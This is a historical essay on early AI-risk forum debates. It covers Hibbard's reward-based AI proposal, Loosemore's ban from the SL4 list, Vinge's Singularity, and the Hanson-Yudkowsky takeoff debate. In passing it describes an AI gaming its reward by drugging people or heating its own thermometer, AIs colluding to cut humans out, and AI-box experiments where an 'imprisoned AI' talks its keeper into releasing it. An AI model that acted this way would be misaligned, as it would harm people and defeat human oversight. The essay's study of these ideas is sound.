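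Hibbard could have made a better case by returning to takeoff speed. In a soft takeoff, people might notice an early AI making small mistakes of this kind and could add smileys to its training examples before it became dangerous. His condition that the AI keep relearning would help it learn from those corrections. Yudkowsky's example required the AI to enter "a drastically different context" before anyone had corrected it. In 2003 the two men had identified takeoff as a central disagreement, but neither mentioned it in June 2006. Yudkowsky also dismissed the six conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" without discussing them one by one.

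Yudkowsky kept his promise, and the published chapter has a footnote with links to Hibbard's rebuttal and his own reply. But he kept the quotation from 2001. He said Hibbard's later papers had no introductory paragraph that would make as much sense to an outside reader, and that the old and new proposals had the same flaw. Hibbard would have preferred a quotation from the 2004 paper, but he thanked Yudkowsky for the footnote.

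In his less gracious rebuttal, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". He also argued that engineers could train even a simple network to tell tiny smileys from human faces. That is true if they think to include smileys in the training, but Yudkowsky was worried about things nobody would think to include. Hibbard did link to both sides of the correspondence, so readers could see the reply to his argument.

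### Hibbard's second thoughts

Six years later, Hibbard publicly admitted a mistake. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that an AI built on his idea would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He cited a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey as descriptions of the general problem. He still thought the smiley argument was wrong, but said it was now moot.

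This error is close to one that Yudkowsky pointed out in 2003. Drugging people into bliss modifies them so that they are easier to satisfy, and Yudkowsky had mentioned euphoride in the same message as the mannequins. Hibbard rejected both examples at the time. By 2006 they were arguing only about smileys, which made it easy for Hibbard to insist that no superintelligence could be so stupid. The drug example was harder to dismiss that way, because an AI could know exactly what a person was and still want to drug them. Hibbard's note doesn't mention the 2003 exchange, so there is no sign that it persuaded him, but he did eventually accept part of the criticism.

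His later papers tried to solve such problems. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) dealt with agents that fool themselves. If an AI's reward depends on a thermometer reading, it can earn the reward by holding a match to the thermometer. Hibbard proposed defining the AI's goal in terms of its model of the world, so that the actual temperature of the room would matter. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which replaced his 2001 idea, proposed an AI with two stages. In the first, it would learn about the world without acting on it. It would begin to act only after it had learned a model of each person's preferences.

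Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, added that an AI should judge future outcomes by what people value today. Such an AI would gain nothing by drugging people into contentment next year, unless that is what they want now.

Nine years after Hibbard compared the Singularity Institute to the Marxists, it gave his two-stage paper a $1,000 prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference. He became one of the institute's research associates during the conference. MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) reported that his two conference papers built on one of the institute's own, and that a public dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, had partly inspired them.

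*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) returned to the question from 2006. Hibbard still argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity was intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", which states Yudkowsky's point more clearly than the smileys did. The two agreed that nobody could write down human values accurately. Hibbard compared the attempt to writing grammar rules for language software, which had worked poorly, while programs that learned from large amounts of real text had done better. People still dispute whether today's AI systems, which learn partly from such text, support his optimism. Hibbard remained more worried that rich and powerful people would use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

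In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that his 2012 ideas were very similar to those in a new book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and called the agreement "a form of vindication". Russell also wanted machines to start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Hibbard wrote that hardly anyone remembered his prize-winning paper.

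### Loosemore and the bank teller

The argument with Loosemore began on 3 May 2006, when Yudkowsky posted the section on the conjunction fallacy from his other draft chapter, on errors of judgement. The section included the question about Linda the bank teller. Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, replied the same day that people in ordinary conversation read between the lines. When they see "bank teller" listed next to "feminist bank teller", they may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer breaks no rule of probability. Loosemore suggested that a careful questioner would add that Linda might or might not be a feminist. He said his explanation needed testing, and that somebody might already have tested it.

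The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already tried the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" in their 1983 paper on the fallacy, and more than half of their subjects still made the mistake. The error was less common with this wording, so Loosemore's explanation may account for some of the wrong answers, but it can't account for all of them.

Loosemore also discussed an experiment in which the subjects couldn't compare the two options. One group estimated the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and gave higher figures, even though any flood in California is also a flood in North America. He suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes. That plausibly explains how people make the mistake, but it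 doesn't show that their estimates were correct.

Loosemore had a better point about futurists such as Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky had accused of committing the fallacy by piling up details. Loosemore wrote that a futurist might be offering several partly independent arguments for one conclusion, in which case multiplying their probabilities would be unfair. If three independent predictions each have a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all three do is 12.5%. But if a conclusion follows from any one of three independent arguments, and each has a 50% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 87.5%. A critic would have to check which kind of case Kurzweil was making.

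Loosemore then asked whether researchers who believed that thought should consist of probability judgements would "blind themselves to the evidence" against their view. He doubted that many people could revise a worldview, since "cognitive dissonance trumps rationality". He thus brought up his opponents' mental limitations before Yudkowsky did so in this dispute.

Yudkowsky answered that this was an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" which researchers had disproved many times. He told Loosemore to read the literature and named two books to start with. This was better than a vague charge of ignorance, because Loosemore could check the books to see whether Yudkowsky was right. But Yudkowsky could have answered the suggestion directly with one sentence about the 1983 wording, and the rest of the list would have learned from it too.

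Loosemore protested that he hadn't made the argument Yudkowsky attacked. He was asking whether the mental processes behind these mistakes might be powerful and useful in themselves. He had discussed such questions with the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, and he named several others who he thought would share his view. He had also tried one of the experiments on himself. In it, people bet on which of three sequences will turn up in a series of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The first sequence is RGRRR, and the second, GRGRRR, adds a G to the front of it. Whenever the second turns up, the first has turned up too, so the first is the better bet. On any particular run of rolls, its chance is about 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for the second. Loosemore chose the second. He explained that he had been hurrying and had noticed the proportions of Gs and Rs, but not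 that the first sequence was shorter.

On 25 August Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the standard explanation in the field. People judge how well a sequence resembles the die, with its many green faces, when they should judge its probability. He added that researchers already regarded such mental shortcuts as often useful, and that some emphasised their evolutionary purpose. The two men agreed on more than their tone suggested. But Loosemore had presented the standard explanation as a challenge to the field, which was good evidence that he didn't know its textbooks well.

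Yudkowsky's other evidence was weaker. He looked up two of the researchers on Loosemore's list, found no papers by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore didn't know who worked in the field. But the list also included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who are well known for their research on judgement. Yudkowsky closed with "RTFM!", an impolite way of telling someone to read the manual. His message didn't address Loosemore's point about independent arguments.

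### The ban

In the message of 25 August, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't accuse Loosemore of bluffing, because Loosemore had "no idea" that the field existed. The next evening Loosemore was reposting his old messages to the list in a numbered series, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), and had reached part nine, his reply from May. Yudkowsky later accused him of dishonesty, according to people who followed the dispute, and banned him from SL4.

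Loosemore gave his version in 2012, in a comment on a critical review of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He said that Yudkowsky had long made derogatory remarks about him and had quoted him out of context. Loosemore had then offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert, proposed by anyone on the list, and to accept the verdict. He said that Yudkowsky banned him only after this offer, and told the other members to stop discussing the matter. He described the institute as a "cult-like community" and said that its supporters had been bringing up the ban against him for six years.

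Muehlhauser described Loosemore differently. In April 2012 Loosemore had complained on Facebook that his contributions to a LessWrong discussion had been "relegated to the trash" after Yudkowsky took an interest in it. Muehlhauser replied that readers had voted them down, and that the site automatically collapsed comments scoring below −3, which anyone could still open with a click. He called the complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest", compared it to the dishonesty he saw in the messages that had led to the ban, and linked to the SL4 archive. He also said he had appreciated several of Loosemore's articles. Loosemore answered that he had never been dishonest in 2006, and that Muehlhauser's later account of their conversation left out the evidence Loosemore had given for this.

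Others who remembered the episode were divided. One had seen many of the emails and thought Loosemore was undiplomatic but "obviously" not the stupid troll Yudkowsky took him for. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically right but the ban was disproportionate, since he had tolerated a member who misunderstood the same mathematical arguments for years. Someone who read the debate in 2012 concluded that Loosemore mostly knew his subject but seemed "somewhat dishonest, or at least extremely imprecise". There was more agreement among them that a ban was too harsh than about whether Loosemore had lied.

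Some of the same readers thought it obnoxious to ask for an outside expert, because they believed facts and logic should settle a scientific argument. But most members of the list hadn't read the literature, so they couldn't tell whether Loosemore had misunderstood it. A psychologist who worked on judgement could have told them without having an opinion about AI or either man. This check would have met Christensen's standard because it wouldn't have relied on the disputed reasoning. Yudkowsky had little to lose by agreeing to it if he was right about the field, and he probably was right about its main findings.

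The ban also drew attention away from Loosemore's objection about AI. The institute assumed that a superintelligence would have a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome so the AI can pursue the highest-scoring one. Loosemore thought such a system would probably be too unstable to reach human-level intelligence. He wrote that a different kind of motivation might be extremely stable and therefore "both friendly and safe". He said he had been trying to discuss this since 2005 and that people had rebuffed him.

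In 2012 a few readers replied to the argument. One asked for his papers, and another pointed out that an AI must be stable to be safe, but that stability isn't enough, because a machine could consistently pursue a terrible goal. This answered one step of the argument well but didn't address his claim that utility functions were the wrong design. Most of the long discussion that followed was about whether he was a liar, whether people had censored him, and what he had meant by saying that the community "ruthlessly suppressed" dissent. He called one reader the "Idiot of the Week". Neither side refuted the other on AI motivation.

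### Why one critic stayed

Hibbard disagreed with Yudkowsky on SL4 for three years, over politics, takeoff and the design of AI, and was not driven out. The list therefore didn't suppress every serious critic, and Loosemore himself said in 2012 that he hadn't meant that it suppressed all dissent. But Loosemore's case shows that the host could end an argument he was part of, and that some members who agreed with the host on the substance thought he had misused that power.

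It is harder to say why the two men fared so differently. Hibbard had published his ideas and Yudkowsky was about to criticise them in a book, so Yudkowsky had reason to care whether outsiders thought him fair. Hibbard was also mostly polite in June 2006, while Loosemore had suggested in May that his opponents were blind to evidence. Thousands of papers supported Yudkowsky on the conjunction fallacy, which may have made him less patient with someone who disputed it. Or he may simply have been fed up by August. Two cases are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

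These two cases also can't show how often SL4 treated critics well or badly, because both critics are unusually easy to trace. Hibbard kept the messages on his own website, and people remember Loosemore's ban partly because he kept complaining about it.

### The end of SL4

As a "topic focus" list, SL4 gave its host, Yudkowsky, wide discretion to remove members or close a subject. That discretion can help, because a small list can become unreadable if two people quarrel every day. Yudkowsky defended strong moderation in general in 2009, writing that a community with truly abusive moderators "is probably not worth saving". He said he supported moderators even when they were his political enemies, because they needed encouragement more than restraint. That argument works best when the moderator has no stake in the dispute. On SL4, nobody else had the authority to tell Yudkowsky that he was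 too involved to judge Loosemore.

The member who had seen many of the 2006 emails recalled that SL4 was quieter for months after the ban, probably because people were disgusted. He added that Goertzel started a new list and many members moved to it. The archive's message numbers are consistent with a decline. The message Muehlhauser linked to, from August 2006, is number 15,895, an average of six to seven messages a day since the list began. By early 2009 the total was under 20,000, so the average since the ban had been four or five a day. But from late 2006 Yudkowsky put much of his writing on Overcoming Bias, so the list would probably have shrunk anyway.

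By 2011 SL4 was effectively defunct, and former members were discussing whether to turn off posting and how to save the archive. One remembered "a bunch of nice things" about it. Rolf Nelson first posted his idea for deterring a hostile AI there, and Wei Dai had several interesting exchanges with Yudkowsky. Justin Corwin reported on his AI-box experiments, in which someone playing an imprisoned AI tries to talk another person into letting it out. Dai's website now hosts a copy of the archive.

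LessWrong let its readers do much of the moderating by voting, so no single person had to decide whether to silence a critic. But voters didn't have to give a reason. One reader in 2012 thought that somebody had voted down all of Loosemore's comments regardless of what they said, including some that had once had positive scores.

LessWrong's moderators could also still ban people, and in August 2025 they banned Said Achmiz, a persistent critic of other people's posts. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) outlined their reasons under headings such as "Weaponized obtuseness and asymmetric effort ratios". Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, objected to the decision, and Achmiz replied that he understood the moderators but disagreed with them about how to run a forum.

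## Organised debates on takeoff

On SL4, Yudkowsky could end an argument he was part of, but he could not end the discussion Hanson organised on the Extropians list in 1998 or their debate on Overcoming Bias ten years later. In both the discussion and the debate, he faced people whose standing equalled or exceeded his own.

### The wall across the future

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson wrote that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it critically. He therefore asked 34 people to comment on one version of the concept, Vinge's. Vinge replied to the comments, and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

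Thirteen of the 34 invitees sent comments. They included three science fiction writers, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson. Hanson had also invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian, and I. J. Good, the statistician who had predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but none of them commented. Most of the thirteen were enthusiasts for future technology, but they were hard on Vinge.

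In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He called things beyond that point "completely unknowable" and compared our chances of understanding posthumans to a goldfish's chances of understanding us.

Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it a good one, because nobody can foresee how actions now would affect it. He thought some predictions were fairly safe, such as that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its values would shape whatever it built.

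Nielsen suggested working out what even a superintelligence couldn't do. It presumably couldn't send signals faster than light. It also couldn't copy an unknown quantum state, a limit that physicists noticed only in 1982, although it follows from equations they had known since the 1920s. There might be many more such limits to find.

Hanson criticised the goldfish analogy. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and they already know a good deal about minds in general. He also complained that many of Vinge's fans used his claim to "regularly rebuke others" for trying to analyse the world after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

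Vinge weakened his claim to a prediction that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that he found it increasingly plausible that a superhuman mind might have extraordinarily good intuition but a conscious part no deeper than ours. He also accepted Nielsen's counterexamples to his own earlier suggestion that any goal people could state and measure would become attainable. He said that his intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim.

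Vinge didn't rebuke his fans, but he wrote that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the takeoff was soft, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". So he didn't use "we can't imagine it" to end the discussion. If Hanson was right about the fans, they were defending a stronger claim than Vinge would have.

### Yudkowsky's two barriers

Yudkowsky answered the critics at length in his essay *Singularity Analysis*, where he also discussed More's doubts about takeoff. He defended incomprehensibility with two arguments.

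He called one the complexity barrier. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, thought that a broad-minded person with enough time could understand anything a posthuman could, because a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of any computer program. Yudkowsky replied that following the steps isn't the same as understanding the program. If a process has a quintillion (10¹⁸) states and no simpler process gives the same output, the brain, with about 10¹⁴ synapses, couldn't represent the whole process.

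This is a good reply to Sullivan, but it doesn't show that posthumans would be unpredictable. Nobody could keep track of the more than 10²⁵ molecules in a litre of water, yet anyone can predict that the water will boil on a hot stove. Yudkowsky saw this possibility himself, and thought he might even bet that the posthuman behaviour people could observe would follow a few simple rules.

The other argument, the simplicity barrier, was that people bring in too many assumptions. Yudkowsky thought that most of human life depends on evolution, everyday physics and the need to predict rivals, and that superintelligence would remove all three. He concluded that anyone making a claim about life after the Singularity should be able to explain it to an AI that starts with no assumptions. This is a demanding but fair test of an argument, since a critic can try to pass it.

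Yudkowsky was less fair to people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after becoming superintelligent. He accused them of wishful thinking and "spectacular failures of imagination". They may have been wrong, but he was also making a prediction, and nobody can predict that posthumans will give up chocolate if nobody can foresee what they will want. He plainly didn't think that incomprehensibility ruled out discussion, since the same essay lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave people alone or preserve something like our present world, and rates each one, from "not plausible" to "moderate probability".

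In 2002 he put a related claim to the test with AI-box wagers against people who couldn't imagine being persuaded.

### An argument about whose Singularity

Once Vinge had softened his claim about what people could know, Hanson turned to timing. In a message of 7 September, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that over the next billion years our descendants might build superhuman minds and a world we can hardly picture. But Vinge thought such minds would probably arrive within decades and transform the world within a few more years.

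Vinge supported this mainly with an analogy. People adapt thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the real world, and computers would run such simulations faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that there might still be too few computers to matter, compared with all the world's brains. Hanson thought that even a world whose thinking was mostly done by computers might double its output only every two years or so, which seemed too slow for what Vinge had described.

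Vinge didn't take up the challenge, and the others couldn't agree on who should. Yudkowsky wrote on 11 September that Vinge's paradigm, "although correct", was too abstract for anyone to analyse for correctness or flaws. If so, it is unclear how he knew it was correct. But he sensibly wanted people to debate specific models with assumptions they could challenge, and he listed six subjects that mattered, including how long computers would keep improving and how a seed AI would develop.

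Hanson answered that he wanted Vinge to defend his own claims or, failing that, general agreement that Vinge hadn't supported them. He thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy, and that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it: "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity." Earth's Singularity is the more important subject, but it made the debate harder to finish, because if a critic refutes one person's account of a real future event, someone else can always offer another. Hanson had chosen Vinge's version to prevent this. On 16 September he gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle", complaining that Vinge wouldn't defend his dramatic opinions about timing.

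Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible. The Singularity appears to a mathematician, who sees models breaking down. A nanotechnologist sees complete control over matter, and an economist called Hanson sees a rapid but knowable revolution like all the others. A "cognitive engineer" called Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, sees intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world. Each trusts his own field above the rest, and at the end "they are still debating". Yudkowsky again attributed disagreement to people's limitations, but this time he included his own and didn't rank anybody.

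Vinge had meanwhile named signs to watch for, which few others in these forums did. If large software projects kept failing because of their complexity, the Singularity might never come. He would take it as a sign that the Singularity was coming if engineers began getting good results from unpredictable systems that seemed more like animals than machines, or if technology caused lasting unemployment. He attached no firm dates or numbers to these signs, but he could have used them to notice that he was wrong.

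### Two models of takeoff

The 2008 debate began on 12 November and ran for about a month, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and many of Hanson and Yudkowsky's comments on them.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge when it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked readers what would persuade them to invest. The next day he gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant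 insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that the tools Engelbart's team built hadn't made the team much faster at building tools. He compared this to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If the man spends the $500, his income rises once, to $100,500. His income keeps growing only if he keeps reinvesting the interest.

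For a stronger kind of feedback, Yudkowsky imagined that everyone who designs and builds computer chips is a mind running on those chips. Let *s* be the speed of the chips, *t* the time on the calendar, and *y* the time that the designers have experienced. In suitable units:

- human designers: *s* = eᵗ, which is steady doubling
- designers running on their own chips: d*y*/d*t* = eʸ, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant

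The second formula goes to infinity when *t* reaches *C*. Roughly, the first doubling takes 18 months. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings ends within 36 months. Yudkowsky said physical limits would stop this and the scenario wasn't realistic. He also thought it left out the most important part, since the designers become faster but no more intelligent.

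Yudkowsky had published a similar calculation in the 1990s, and Hanson had objected during the 1998 discussion that doubling the number of people in computer research wouldn't halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky's answer by 2008 was that faster researchers aren't the same as more researchers. Ten thousand people working for one year can't do what a hundred people can do in a hundred years, because later work has to build on earlier work.

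Hanson's own model depended on a distinction between a system's architecture, its few most important design choices, and its content, the many small parts that can be added or swapped. He imagined many AI developers who follow common standards, sell to real customers and share content. In this model, if AIs improve mostly by gaining content, one firm's discovery soon helps the others through trade or leaks, and no firm gets far ahead.

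| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes off | One project, whose AI redesigns itself | Many firms that trade partial advances |
| Main source of progress | Deep insights into how to build a mind | Large amounts of accumulated content |
| Speed | Perhaps less than a week from below human level to above it | World output doubling every week to month |
| Main precedents | The origin of life and of human intelligence | Farming and industry |
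| Sharing between AIs | Difficult, because each design represents knowledge differently | Common, because standards and leaks encourage it |

Hanson was a skeptic only by comparison with Yudkowsky. He thought history gave reason to watch for the economy to start doubling every month within the next century, after a transition lasting several years. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The two mainly disagreed about whether the change would happen inside one project.

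Hanson and Yudkowsky could also work together. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead, such as information leaks and how much depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and proposed more, many of which Hanson added.

Whether one AI would outrun the rest mattered for safety, but Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs as a group could leave people behind even if no single AI pulled ahead. They might then agree to cut slow, unproductive humans out of the system. Hanson replied that the AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would be wary of weakening those institutions by robbing anyone. His reply assumes that AIs couldn't find a way to protect each other's property without also protecting ours.

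### Tested ideas and untested ones

Hanson's most persistent complaint was that Yudkowsky relied on his own new theories, while Hanson relied where he could on ideas that hundreds of growth economists had spent decades checking against data and each other.

In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky replied that the same data can fit several descriptions that predict different futures. Computer speeds had doubled steadily, whether measured against years or against hours of researchers' thought. Both descriptions fit history equally well because people have always thought at about the same speed, but they give different predictions once researchers run on computers. In another example, an economic theory treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, so that 100 ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 possible combinations. The theory relies only on this being more than anyone can explore,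 so data that fit it support that claim but do little to show that new ideas really come from combining three old ones.

Yudkowsky asked which well-tested model could predict what would happen to chip progress if researchers ran on chips. Hanson offered a paper of his own, which he called "early and crude". Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson didn't give a number. He explained that simple models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity of labour. He eventually agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently.

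Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in this exchange. Economists had tested their models on human economies, but Hanson was extending them to a case nobody had observed. This only put the two men in a similar position, though, and left Yudkowsky's theory no better tested than before.

Hanson did better against the claim that an AI would either stall or explode. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI running on two-gigahertz processors would probably take off in either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them isn't wide. At that speed, those steps would take about six days and about 160 years, respectively. Yudkowsky suggested that his view might sound "less shocking" if Hanson talked about 10¹⁵ operations instead of a week.

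The range looks narrow on a scale that runs from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe, but it contains nearly every speed of takeoff that anyone else was proposing. There would be good reason to expect a takeoff inside it if the AI had to wait for factories, experiments or customers. Hanson compared himself to a woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He also noted that a start-up could use the same argument to claim that its profits would either stay tiny or reach billions. Investors would be right to ignore this, because very few start-ups make billions. Yudkowsky replied that some do, and that he expected most AI designs to fail too.

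### "Is That Your True Rejection?"

On 6 December Yudkowsky discussed why people so often fail to resolve disagreements. Some people told him they rejected his views because he had no PhD. He suspected they had rejected them at once because the views sounded like science fiction or a cult, and had looked for a reason afterwards. His evidence was that removing such objections rarely helped. The Singularity Institute had made Goertzel, who had a PhD, its director of research, and as far as Yudkowsky could tell, "nothing changes".

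Hanson answered that a person needn't have one true objection, because many considerations can add up to a judgement. One reasonable consideration is whether qualified people have reviewed the claim. Another problem with looking for a critic's true rejection is that an objection raised as an afterthought may still be right. For example, new chips take months to make, even if the person who points this out already disliked the idea of a hard takeoff.

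Yudkowsky knew the method could be abused. He warned that "attempts to directly, publicly psychoanalyze the Other" tend to ruin a conversation. He proposed that debaters could fairly ask whether an opponent's view came from an intuition or from the outlook of a profession, but should leave more embarrassing explanations, such as pride or fear of having been wrong, to the opponent's conscience.

He tried to follow this rule two days later in "True Sources of Disagreement". He reported that he had exhausted himself on a walk by asking why he believed that AI depended on large insights, and he didn't think Hanson could have done that work for him. He guessed that economics had led Hanson to treat future minds as sealed boxes, much like humans but cheaper. He wrote that his own profession had to escape the "tiny human dot" in the space of possible minds, where narrow experience had dulled people's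 imaginations.

This repeated the old charge of failed imagination, but more politely and with a supporting argument. Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson applied his standard of testing evenly, and suggested that each of them might have emotional reasons for his position. Hanson replied with corrections, pointing out, for example, that he had written about communities of faster minds and had predicted much faster growth than Yudkowsky had attributed to him. Yudkowsky accepted the growth figure and promised to change the text.

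Hanson also diagnosed those who disagreed with him. He wrote that the idea of a few powerful insights flattered "Einstein wannabes", and he compared complaints about economists' simple models to those made by people who favour rent control or the gold standard. In "Two Visions of Heritage" he summarised Yudkowsky's view as a story where a team of geniuses makes "a God to rule us all", and called his own view "a dry account" of impersonal forces. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had written a biblical parody that made fun of everyone, including himself.

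Hanson and Yudkowsky handled the question of expertise much better than Yudkowsky and Loosemore had in 2006. When Yudkowsky said he wanted to know exactly which ideas economists regarded as tested, Hanson suggested asking his colleague Garrett Jones, who specialised in intelligence and economic growth. Yudkowsky was interested, but first asked whether Hanson had already discussed the matter with Jones. He said he wouldn't use one of his own acquaintances as a referee for the same reason. Hanson replied that Jones had seen and liked his growth paper but hadn't talked with him about Yudkowsky's ideas. The comments printed under the post don't include a verdict from Jones.

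Yudkowsky's closing thoughts, published on 10 December, were gloomier. He wrote that when two people trace a dispute back to how much each trusts the other's reasoning, it "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". People justify continuing to disagree by saying that the other side has plainly flawed arguments, isn't listening, or trusts itself too much. He noted that creationists say all three about scientists.

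### What each of them conceded

Hanson granted that evolution had probably left large improvements in the design of minds for people to find. He also accepted that one competitor can sometimes win everything, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. But he saw no evidence that anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly.

Yudkowsky conceded that untested theories usually fail, and that a self-improving AI could get stuck for a very long time. He made his most important clarification in a comment on 10 December, after Hanson had taken him to mean that an AI would improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could develop nanotechnology, and more after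 that.

Three days earlier, in one of his best arguments, Hanson had imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's power and so helping it find the next. Together they would multiply its power by about a million, which Hanson called "nowhere near enough". But a million is six orders of magnitude, the top of the range Yudkowsky now gave for reaching nanotechnology. Twenty such insights in quick succession is still a demanding assumption. The two men had debated for a month before discovering that they had different amounts of growth in mind.

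The years before the critical point mattered too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's closing post, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), observed that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it.

Each man gave some idea of what could change his mind. Hanson asked for evidence of a "dense sequence" of powerful insights, either in AI research or in the evolution of the brain, but didn't say how many would be enough. He also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, a claim that others could check later.

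Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, chip speeds would double every 19 months instead of every 18, and he invited chip designers to correct him. Hanson later wrote that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to disagree. If Harris was right, computers had been helping to design better computers for decades, and the result had been steady doubling with no explosion. The obvious explanation would be that chips also get harder to improve. Yudkowsky's other tests, such as asking himself how worried he was about having to write an excuse later, could help him gauge his own confidence but gave nobody else a way to check whether he was right.

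### Later rounds

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists had. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the totals don't show how many changed their minds. Hanson made little of his narrow win because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

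In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of long written conversations with younger researchers, starting with Richard Ngo, who was then at OpenAI. Ngo asked what Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had successfully predicted in advance, a question close to Hanson's demand for tested ideas. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, read the exchange and thought the main disagreement was about the space of possible minds and what it implied for takeoff. Yudkowsky had said much the same about his disagreement with Hanson in 2008.

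Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, took a position closer to Hanson's. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. He had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for something to bet on, which was surprisingly hard because they expected similar things in the near future. They chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16% and Christiano 8%. The bet improved on the 2008 debate because it had a date and an observable result. But it could not have settled much, because the two forecasts were too close. When an AI reached the standard in July 2025, an observer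 who had trusted the two men equally should have moved from even odds to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had thought this outcome about twice as likely as Christiano had.

Four veterans of the Extropian years met again in a panel discussion reported in January 2026. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could make AI safe while the people building it couldn't understand how it worked. Sandberg hoped that approximate safety might be enough. Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer and designer, doubted that alignment made much sense when people don't agree with one another. More, who in 1998 had expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", now stressed the harm of waiting, because ageing kills everyone and a superhuman AI might help to cure it. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularitarian list in 1999 for much the same reason.

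## How Yudkowsky's view of AI safety was reversed

When Yudkowsky founded the Singularitarian list in 1999, he thought a superintelligence would probably work out what is right and do it. By the time he debated Hanson in 2008, he expected one to kill everybody unless its designers had first solved a very hard problem. In a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008, a few weeks before the debate, he described how he had changed his mind. Nobody else in these forums documented such a large change. The archives also hold much of what he wrote before and during the change, so readers can check his later account against it.

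### "Almost certainly" and "of course"

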